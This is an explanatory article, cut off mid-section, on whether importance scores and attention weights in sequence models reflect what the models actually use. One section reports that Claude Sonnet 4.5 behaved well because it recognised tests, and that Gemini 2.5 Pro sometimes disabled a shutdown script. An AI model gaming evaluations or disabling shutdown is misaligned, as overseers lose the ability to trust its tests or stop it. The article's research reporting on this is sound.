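# Testing whether hand-assigned importance weights in sequence models reflect what the model uses

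## What an importance score is and how it gets its label

A sequence model is a program that takes items in a fixed order, such as the words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a translation or a guess at the next word. Most current sequence models are neural networks, which contain a very large number of values that training adjusts until the outputs are good. People who build or study these models often want to know which parts of the input or the model matter most to a given output. An importance score is a number meant to show how much a part matters. It may be a weight inside the model that multiplies a signal, or an analyst may attach it from outside, for example as a shade of colour over each input word.

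A label is the meaning that a person gives to a number inside a model. If a programmer calls a weight of 0.8 "importance", only the number enters the model's arithmetic, and the output would be the same under any other variable name. The label is right if the input with that weight drives most of the output. It can be wrong because the rest of the model may shrink or even reverse that input's contribution. An engineer who deletes a chatbot's lowest-scoring memories to save space is assuming that the label is right.

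### From tokens to log-probabilities

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, now the dominant kind of sequence model. Its input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Any value or vector the model computes along the way is called an activation.

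At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer. Attn is the attention step, which moves information between positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and its input $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Since each step is an addition, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Later layers take the whole sum as input and can respond to it nonlinearly, so each addition can't be treated as a separate share of the responsibility for the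 output. Transformers also rescale the stream between steps. Barez and colleagues leave this rescaling, called layer normalisation, out of the formula and describe it as a reweighting of the contributions. As a result, a large addition in an early layer may have little effect on the output.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of the sentence is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probability is also convenient for measuring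 effects, because any change that halves a token's probability lowers its log-probability by 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

### Attention weights and gates

Attention lets one position draw on others. From the vector at each position the model computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $j$ by taking their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), and applies softmax to get the attention weights $a_{tj}$. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

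$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\, v_j$$

For all positions at once, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, briefly explains why $d$ appears. If the entries of queries and keys have a variance of about 1, the dot product of a query and a key has a variance of about $d$. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, long vectors would give such large scores that softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position early in training.

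For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after the division. The weights at one position add up to 1, so one input can gain weight only if others lose it. A layer also runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, so there is no single attention weight between two words, even within one layer.

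A gate is simpler. It is a learned number that multiplies a signal $y$ and so lets more or less of it through:

$$y' = g \cdot y, \qquad g = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $x$ is an activation, and the model learns $w$ and $b$ during training. Gates are older than transformers and are still in use. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 30 variants of gated attention and found that a sigmoid gate on each head's output consistently improved performance.

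Unlike attention weights, gates do not share a fixed total, so all of them can be near 1 at once. Where a gate follows attention, the two factors multiply. A token with an attention weight of 0.67 in a head whose gate is 0.1 enters the residual stream with a factor of 0.067, while a token with a weight of 0.24 in a head with a fully open gate enters with a factor of 0.24. An input's effective weight is the total factor by which it reaches the output after everything later in the model has acted on it, and no single intermediate value gives it.

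### Three ways a number comes to be called importance

In the plainest case a person chooses the number. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulation of human behaviour in which each character, run by a language model, keeps a log of observations. The log is too long for the model to read at once, so a formula ranks the memories:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

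The recency score decays exponentially with time. Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation. The designers ask the language model to rate the memory's importance from 1 to 10. They scale all three scores to the range from 0 to 1 and set every $\alpha$ to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories for AI agents still use this scheme.

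Other weights are just as easy to choose. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the formula for agents that write software, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2.0 for importance and 3.0 for relevance. Suppose two memories both have a relevance of 0.5, but one has an importance of 1.0 and a recency of 0.1, and the other has an importance of 0.2 and a recency of 1.0. With the original weights, the recent memory scores higher, 1.7 to 1.6. With the adapted weights, the important one scores higher, 3.55 to 2.4. Both ratings are called "importance", but the 2023 rating separates mundane memories from core ones, while the coding agents' rating concerns how relevant an item will be to later work on the software.

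Those weights act outside the language model, on the choice of what it reads. A person can also fix a number inside the network. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score before the softmax:

$$q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} \; - \; m\,(t - j)$$

The designers fixed a different slope $m$ for each head before training. With a slope of 0.5, a token four places back loses 2 points from its score, which multiplies its unnormalised attention weight by about 0.14. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) reports that most published ALiBi models keep the original slopes. The designers describe the effect as a bias towards recency. The penalty certainly exists, but it is less certain how much distance matters to the finished model, since training shapes the queries and keys around the fixed penalty and can offset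 part of it.

Designers often name a quantity in a model and leave its values to training. A clear example is the attention weight that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) brought into machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their network computes a new weighted sum over the source sentence for each word of the translation. They wrote that the weight "reflects the importance" of a source position in producing the next word, but training set the values to improve the translations.

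On English-to-French translation, Bahdanau and colleagues' network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable network without attention. They also plotted the weights and found that these agreed well with their intuition. For example, when the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words to produce "l'", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. These results show that the mechanism is useful and that its weights look sensible, but not whether a source word with a larger weight has a larger effect on the translation. That question became the subject of an open dispute in 2019.

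An analyst can also derive an importance score from a finished model. Some analysts score each input word. Others look for a direction in the activations, measure how far each activation points along it, and name the direction after whatever seems to make the measurement rise. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that decomposes an activation into many such directions, called features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They caution that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

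Here the analyst, or increasingly a language model, supplies the name last. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label concepts in a library of more than 33,000, and describes how that can go wrong. When a group of words belong together only because of their spelling or form, the labelling model can still give the group a confident-sounding name, and a second model given the same evidence may rate the name as coherent. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) therefore runs two separate checks, one on whether the evidence supports the name and one on whether the model being studied uses what the name describes.

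### McDermott's warning

The worry about names is older than these models. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper mocking sloppy habits in the field, which McDermott admitted sharing. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Ireson-Paine explains in an appreciation of the paper as a name that describes what the programmer wants the code to do, when it should describe what the code does.

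*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage from McDermott, whose examples are program parts called UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and will probably mislead other people and "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

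Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and can shape how experts think without their noticing, even if experts use them as shorthand and know what they stand for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, takes a milder position. It argues that the terms are useful as long as writers make their scope explicit and don't move from comparing functions to making claims about underlying capacities.

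The milder position seems workable for an importance score, provided that someone states the scope. By construction, $\alpha_2$ is the factor by which the retrieval formula multiplies the rating. Describing it as "how much this memory matters to the character's next action" makes a claim about the world that the formula does not establish. Importance is also an easier word to test than understanding. If the variable were called G0034, a researcher could still record how the program computes it, where the program uses it and what happens to the output when it changes. The name "importance" is justified if those records match what the word leads readers to expect.

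Some researchers would ask for more than a description in human terms. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoder features, requires that a feature named after a human concept work in the computation much as the concept works for people. In *VASAE* (2026), a method that ties features to words from the model's own vocabulary, the name is a starting point for inspection. Researchers must still establish the feature's role from when it activates, what it connects to and what changes when they intervene.

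### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that many researchers failed to separate two existing criteria for judging explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

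User studies cannot show whether highlighted words are the ones a model used. In a second invented case, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

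Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could recognise the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They apply the same standard to models with a built-in explanation, such as attention weights, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified. This matters particularly for hand-set weights. A designer picks such a weight because it seems reasonable, so its plausibility is no evidence that the model follows it.

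They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes faithfulness as an open problem because the indirect measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

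### Four tools and four questions

Most of the indirect measures come from four techniques.

To ablate a component $c$, a researcher removes it or replaces its value with an uninformative one, such as zero or an average, and leaves the rest of the model alone. The effect is the change in the output, for example in the log-probability of the correct token $y$ given the input $x$: $\Delta = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{without } c)$.

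In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input: $h(x) \leftarrow h(x')$. If the label is right, the output should change as the label predicts.

An attribution method divides responsibility for an output among inputs or components, often by measuring how fast the output changes when each one changes slightly. In many versions, the shares $A_i$ add up to the difference between the outputs on the real input $x$ and a blank input $x_0$: $\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$.

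A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property $z$ from another model's activations $h$, often with a formula as simple as $\hat{z} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about $z$, though the original model may not use it.

These techniques are suited to different questions, and a label such as "importance" raises four questions. Suppose a model drafts replies to customers, and its designer gives the customer's last message a weight of 0.8 and an earlier message 0.2.

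1. **Is the information there?** A probe can test whether the activations in later layers still show which message had the larger weight. If it fails, the difference may have vanished on the way, or it may survive in a form that the probe cannot read.
2. **Does the output depend on it?** The researcher can set both weights to 0.5 and run the model again. If the replies and their log-probabilities stay the same, the model is not using the difference between the weights, however clearly a probe can detect it.
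3. **Does the dependence have the size and sign that the label implies?** Suppose that removing the last message lowers the log-probability of a good reply by 0.1, and removing the earlier one lowers it by 0.9. The output depends on both messages, but the order is the reverse of what the weights suggest. If removing the last message made a good reply more likely, the sign would be wrong too, at least for anyone who takes "important" to mean "helpful".
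4. **Would another label fit as well?** Suppose instead that every result comes out as the designer hoped. The last message is also the most recent, and it may usually be the one that contains the question. "Recency" or "contains a question" would then predict the same results as "importance". To separate the labels, the researcher needs conversations in which they disagree, such as one where the customer asks the question first and then sends a message that only says thank you.

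## Three views of what makes a score a measure of importance

Researchers disagree about how many of these four questions someone must answer before calling a number "importance". Some accept a weight as a measure of importance because the model uses it to compute its output. Others accept it only after seeing that changing the weight changes the output. A third group thinks even that test doesn't settle whether "importance" is the right label, because a different label may predict the same result.

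An example from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) helps to compare the three views. A model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and answers the question "Where is Sandra?" Its largest attention weight falls on the second "garden", as a reader would hope. When Jain and Wallace shifted the weight to the first "garden", where John went, the output stayed almost the same. From this and many similar results, they concluded that people should not treat standard attention weights as meaningful explanations.

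### Reading the weight directly

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the simplest version of the direct reading. It describes attention weights as "a direct indication" of which parts of the data are most important to the model, but adds that researchers dispute whether this amounts to an explanation.

This view is appealing partly because the weight lies on the path from input to output. An attention weight multiplies everything that one position sends to another through an attention head, so a weight of 0 blocks all of it. The model would run the same way without a score that an analyst attaches afterwards. Reading the weights also takes little extra compute, since the model calculates them anyway. One set of hospital discharge summaries in the 2019 experiments averages 1,858 tokens, so measuring importance by removing one token at a time would take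 about 1,858 extra runs per summary.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) is the best-known defence. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a trained model's attention weights are not arbitrary, because the component that computes them was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each input, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore see no reason to treat those weights as an equally faithful account.

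Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the logic of the argument. Many sets of weights can lead to the same output, especially if the output is a single number. An average film review in the experiments has 179 tokens, so the classifier has 179 weights to combine into one score. For example, if three words have the values 4, 2 and 0, the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total of 2, and so do the weights 0, 1 and 0. A model that used the first set still reached its answer without the middle word. They conclude that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. This would account for the garden example, where both words name the right place and either could supply the answer, but the model drew mainly on the second.

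This defence is more modest than the survey's wording. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what someone means by "explanation", and they propose tests for when it does. They also accept that attention weights should correlate with independent measures of importance, and they found Jain and Wallace's evidence of weak correlation convincing. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses the argument, describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the highest attention scores. The paper claims "at least some partial transparency" for the scores, and supports this direct reading with an intervention, removing the top sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

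The defence is also somewhat weaker when a person chose the weight, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument relies on the weights and the rest of the model having been trained together. ALiBi's penalty on distance is fixed, but the rest of the network at least learned to work with it. The language model in *Generative Agents* was not trained with the weights in its memory formula. Those weights are on the path to the output, since they determine what the model receives, but their values are evidence only of what the designers thought reasonable.

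### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, made a related case for reading a network's neurons directly. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a layer's MLP, and its activation is a single number. Many researchers had given up on neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them, usually by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder.

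Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence and that a network's own mechanisms are "its legible building blocks". In Cammarata's view, most neurons that look mixed began with one job and grew into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single thing.

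Cammarata and the defenders of attention share a reason for studying the model's own parts. The network computes with its neurons, while a second model only approximates the network. But Cammarata's claim is about what a neuron means, and an importance score is about how much something matters. A neuron that responds only to mentions of the Titanic has a clear meaning, but later layers may make little use of it. Another neuron might determine the answer but have no short description.

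*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, tested the two claims separately. It tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons would fire. Learning which activations mattered required switching some off. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

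An accurate description of when a neuron fires can still leave out its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the model more likely to output the word "John". It does this both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with writing a Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

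Cammarata's essay drew both praise and strong criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

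The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may therefore be easy to describe while the computation as a whole gets harder to follow. The essay changes less for importance scores than its title suggests, because researchers would still have to measure each neuron's effect even if every neuron had a clear name.

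### Changing the weight to see what happens

Critics of direct reading argue that calling a message important to a reply means that the reply would have been different, or less likely, without it. This is a counterfactual claim. The weight describes a run that included the message, and that run alone cannot show what the model would have produced without it.

In most sciences, being unable to observe the same case with and without a change is a serious obstacle. A doctor never sees the same patient both treated and untreated, and has to compare groups of patients instead. A researcher with access to a neural network can run it twice on the same input, change one value the second time, and compare the outputs. Since everything else is fixed, any difference is due to the change. This makes it hard to justify relying only on indirect evidence.

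The most tempting indirect evidence is correlation. Suppose that across thousands of inputs, the output rises whenever the weight rises. A standard notation for causal claims separates what this shows from what an importance score needs:

$$P(Y \mid W = w) \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(W = w))$$

The left expression is the distribution of the output $Y$ among inputs where the weight $W$ happened to equal $w$. The right expression is the distribution of $Y$ when a researcher sets $W$ to $w$ on every input. The two can differ in either direction.

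Suppose a model scores film reviews by counting words of praise, $X$, and outputs $Y = 2X$. One of its heads also gives a passage more weight the more praise it contains, say $W = 0.1X$, but a closed gate blocks the head's output. $W$ and $Y$ are perfectly correlated because both depend on the praise in the review, but changing $W$ does not change $Y$.

In another model, the verdict on a review is $Y = W \cdot V$, where $W$ is the weight on the review's strongest adjective, and $V$ is $+1$ if the adjective is praise and $-1$ if it is a complaint. If praise and complaints are equally common at every weight, the correlation between $W$ and $Y$ is zero, even though doubling the weight doubles the strength of every verdict. Judging the weight by its correlation with the output would therefore make it seem unimportant, when it alone determines how strong the verdict is.

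Correlation is even less useful for many hand-set weights, because they never vary. If a designer fixes $\alpha_2$ at 1, the data contain no variation in it to correlate with anything, so the only way to learn what the weight does is to change it.

Jain and Wallace use the same reasoning when they argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) reach a similar view in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, which derives exact formulas for several kinds of explanation in a single-layer transformer. They conclude that methods which change the input, or measure how sensitive the output is to it, capture more useful information than attention weights alone. One reason is that the softmax never gives a negative weight. In their example of a sentiment classifier, every method gave a high score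 to the word "questionable", but the attention weights could not show that the word counted against a positive verdict.

An interventionist can accept that attention is "an explanation" and still think the garden example was read too specifically. The output hardly depended on which "garden" received the weight, but it may well have depended on some "garden" receiving it. A researcher could check by moving the weight to "travelled". If the output changed, "this word was important" should apply to "garden" wherever it occurs, not just to the second occurrence.

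Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwriting weights still applies, though. Forcing a value on a model may put the model into a state that never arises in ordinary use. A large change in the output may then show that the intervention broke something, and no change may mean only that another part of the model compensated. Intervening addresses the right question, but the result holds only for the replacement the researcher chose.

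### Several explanations can pass the same test

Suppose instead that John goes to the kitchen before Sandra goes to the garden. A researcher deletes "garden", and the model no longer answers correctly. Deleting "kitchen" has no effect. These results support two explanations equally well. The attention weight on "garden" may mark the word that answers the question, or it may mark the last place named in the story, which the model repeats.

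*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this kind of ambiguity is the main reason findings about the insides of models so often fail to hold up. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods have produced similar false findings, including plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

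A statistical correction resolved the salmon case, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence. With probes and attributions, this happens because many patterns fit the same data. With interventions, the usual cause is overdetermination, where several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Ablating one of them may change nothing, and a researcher who stops there will wrongly call it unimportant.

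The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, and to grade it by how well it predicts the answers to questions about the network. If $q$ is a question, such as "what would the output be if this weight were 0?", the expected error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the answer the real network gives, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the gap between them. $\mu$ is the range of questions, including how often each kind comes up. The evidence can identify an explanation if it alone has the lowest error, but if several tie, an honest report includes all of them.

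In the story example, suppose we want to know which place name the model needs for its answer. Let $D$ be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, and assume the model uses Sandra's name to find the answer. If Sandra's sentence always comes last, both explanations have an error of 0. If it comes first in a quarter of the stories, and John goes to a different place, "the last place named" has an error of 0.25 and "the word that answers the question" still has 0. Adding more stories in which Sandra's sentence comes last would not distinguish the two explanations.

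This is also why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting findings with a margin of error. A researcher tests a limited number of inputs and has to choose a replacement value, and other choices would have given somewhat different numbers. An effect of 0.9 in one set of 20 conversations might be 0.4 in the next. The paper also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, which a researcher risks doing by labeling an attention weight "importance".

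Some researchers take the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm, which good enough methods will find. The paper argues that realists can keep this view but still need evidence that fits the true algorithm and excludes the others. A harder problem for the proposal is that researchers choose which alternatives to compare with "importance". If they choose implausible ones, "importance" will easily win, and the paper acknowledges that its framework cannot prevent this. The framework can only require researchers to publish their list of alternatives, so that readers can think of a better one.

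### Judging a label by whether it helps

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now judges its work by whether it helps with a task that gives clear feedback and stands in for a larger goal, such as making advanced AI safe.

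They explain the change partly by their own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to improve measures such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. They came to think that they had learned little from these scores about whether the features were useful, and more from trying the features on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few such features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

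In the post's main success story, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in the activations that they associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. For a pragmatist, the direction was useful because it helped to repair a broken test, whether or not "evaluation awareness" is exactly the right label for it.

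Pragmatists can also test the names given to behaviours, often without looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. One description of the behaviour was "resisting shutdown", but after reading the model's written reasoning, they suspected it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it clearly that shutdown took precedence, it complied every time. Resistance and confusion predicted different responses to the clearer instruction, so changing the prompt was enough to choose between them.

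*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard will crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and a pragmatist compares it with black-box methods that take few. The field then keeps whatever improves the numbers, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Nanda and colleagues partly agree, and think some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research. For them, a risky prediction that comes true also counts as a task, so their view is closer to the statistical one than the word "pragmatic" suggests.

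An engineer can run a simple pragmatic test of an importance score by deleting the lowest-rated memories and seeing whether the agent still does its job. But success would not show that the ratings measure importance. If the highest ratings mostly go to recent memories, deleting the oldest ones might work just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no comparison and no margin of error.

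### Where the views part

Some of the dispute is about the word "explanation", and no experiment will settle that. Nobody denies that attention weights take part in the computation, or that an intervention can mislead. The remaining disagreements are about facts that researchers can investigate:

1. Does a finished model respond to a weight that a person fixed? Someone who reads weights directly would expect so, since the weight is on the path. But training may have taught the rest of the model to offset it.
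2. Does an input with a larger learned weight have a larger effect on the output? Direct reading depends on this, at least as a general tendency.
3. When different measures of importance disagree, which one should a weight match? Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that checking one measure against another assumes that one of them is nearly right. Models whose inner workings are already known would offer a better standard.
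4. Does the model use the information that a probe finds in its activations? A probe's success is a correlation, so interventionists would want to remove the information and see whether the output suffers.
5. How much of an ablation's effect comes from the missing component, and how much from the unusual state in which the ablation leaves the model? Different replacement values should give similar results if the component itself is responsible.
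6. If an intervention has the effect that a label predicts, does any rival label predict it too? This is the main disagreement between those who stop at a causal effect and those who want findings tested against other explanations.
7. Does acting on the score work better than a simple alternative, such as keeping the most recent items? A pragmatist would ask this before any of the others.

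## Whether a model uses weights that were set by hand

If a designer fixes a weight and trains the rest of the model, training may cancel the weight's effect without leaving any sign in the code. Whether this happens depends on what the model can still adjust after it applies the weight. An example with three inputs is small enough to solve exactly.

### Three inputs and a plain sum

Suppose a model receives three independent inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its designer multiplies them by importance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct output is the unweighted sum, $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, so all three inputs matter equally.

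Suppose also that training can learn a separate multiplier $m_i$ for each weighted input:

$$\hat{y} = m_1(0.6\,x_1) + m_2(0.3\,x_2) + m_3(0.1\,x_3)$$

Because the inputs are independent, the products of different inputs average to zero, and the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - \hat{y})^2\right] = (1 - 0.6\,m_1)^2 + (1 - 0.3\,m_2)^2 + (1 - 0.1\,m_3)^2$$

Each term falls to zero when the multiplier is 1 divided by the hand-set weight, so training sets the multipliers to 1.67, 3.33 and 10. Every effective weight is then 1. The model makes no errors, and the designer's ranking has no effect on its output, although the code still multiplies the inputs by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

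Now suppose that all three inputs have to share one multiplier $m$. The hand-set weights add up to 1 and their squares add up to 0.46, so the error becomes

$$(1 - 0.6\,m)^2 + (1 - 0.3\,m)^2 + (1 - 0.1\,m)^2 = 3 - 2m + 0.46\,m^2$$

The error is lowest at $m = 1/0.46 = 2.17$, where it is 0.83. The effective weights are then 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22, which keep the designer's ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. Since $y$ has a variance of 3, the share of variance the model explains is $R^2 = 1 - 0.83/3 = 0.72$. The model does follow the designer's ranking, but doing so lowers its accuracy.

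A neural network can apply a separate multiplier to each weighted input if each one reaches the next layer through its own learned weights. If the network first adds the weighted inputs into one number, any later multiplier applies to all of them equally. Attention falls between these cases because it adds vectors. A later layer can rescale two inputs separately if their vectors point in different directions, but not if they point in the same direction.

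Even with separate multipliers, training may not cancel the weights completely. One reason is that designers often add a penalty $\lambda$ on the squares of a model's learned weights, called L2 regularisation, which makes large multipliers costly. With a penalty of $\lambda(m_1^2 + m_2^2 + m_3^2)$, the effective weight of an input with hand-set weight $w$ is

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + \lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ this gives 0.78, 0.47 and 0.09, which is more unequal than the designer asked for.

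Another reason is that the result depends on how long the model has trained. Suppose the multipliers start at 1 and training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each multiplier to reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1 on half the squared error, each step closes 3.6% of the gap between the first input's effective weight and 1, but only 0.9% for the second input and 0.1% for the third. After 100 steps, the effective weights are 0.99, 0.72 and 0.19. After 5,000 steps, all three are above 0.99. A test after 100 steps would therefore show the model following the designer's ranking, even though the finished model weights the three inputs almost equally.

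### Weights on training examples

Much larger networks show the same fading when the hand-set weights apply to training examples. A bank that trains a fraud detector may want each rare case of fraud to count for more than an ordinary payment. It can multiply each example's error $\ell$ by a weight before adding up the total that training tries to reduce:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

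Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), tested importance weighting across several tasks, data sets and kinds of network, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but it then faded. For most ratios, the fully trained networks were indistinguishable from networks trained without importance weights.

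*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation of this result for networks that can separate their training data, meaning that they put every training example in the right class. Roughly, an example the network already classifies confidently has an error close to zero, which stays small even when multiplied by 256. A network that is too small to fit all its data, or that stops training early, should still respond to the weights.

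Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation restored part of the effect. They found this perplexing because the strength of an importance weight then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting. The three-input model behaves similarly, because $\lambda$ appears in the formula for its effective weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which designers often use for the same purpose as L2, did not restore the effect. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also restores part of it. A bank that reports weighting fraud at 256 to 1 therefore reveals little about its finished detector unless it also reports how it trained the detector.

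### Fixed attention in translation models

A weight inside the network can be harder to cancel. In 2020, two groups trained translation models with some attention weights set by hand. These models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Self-attention moves information between words of the same sentence, and cross-attention moves it from the source sentence to the translation.

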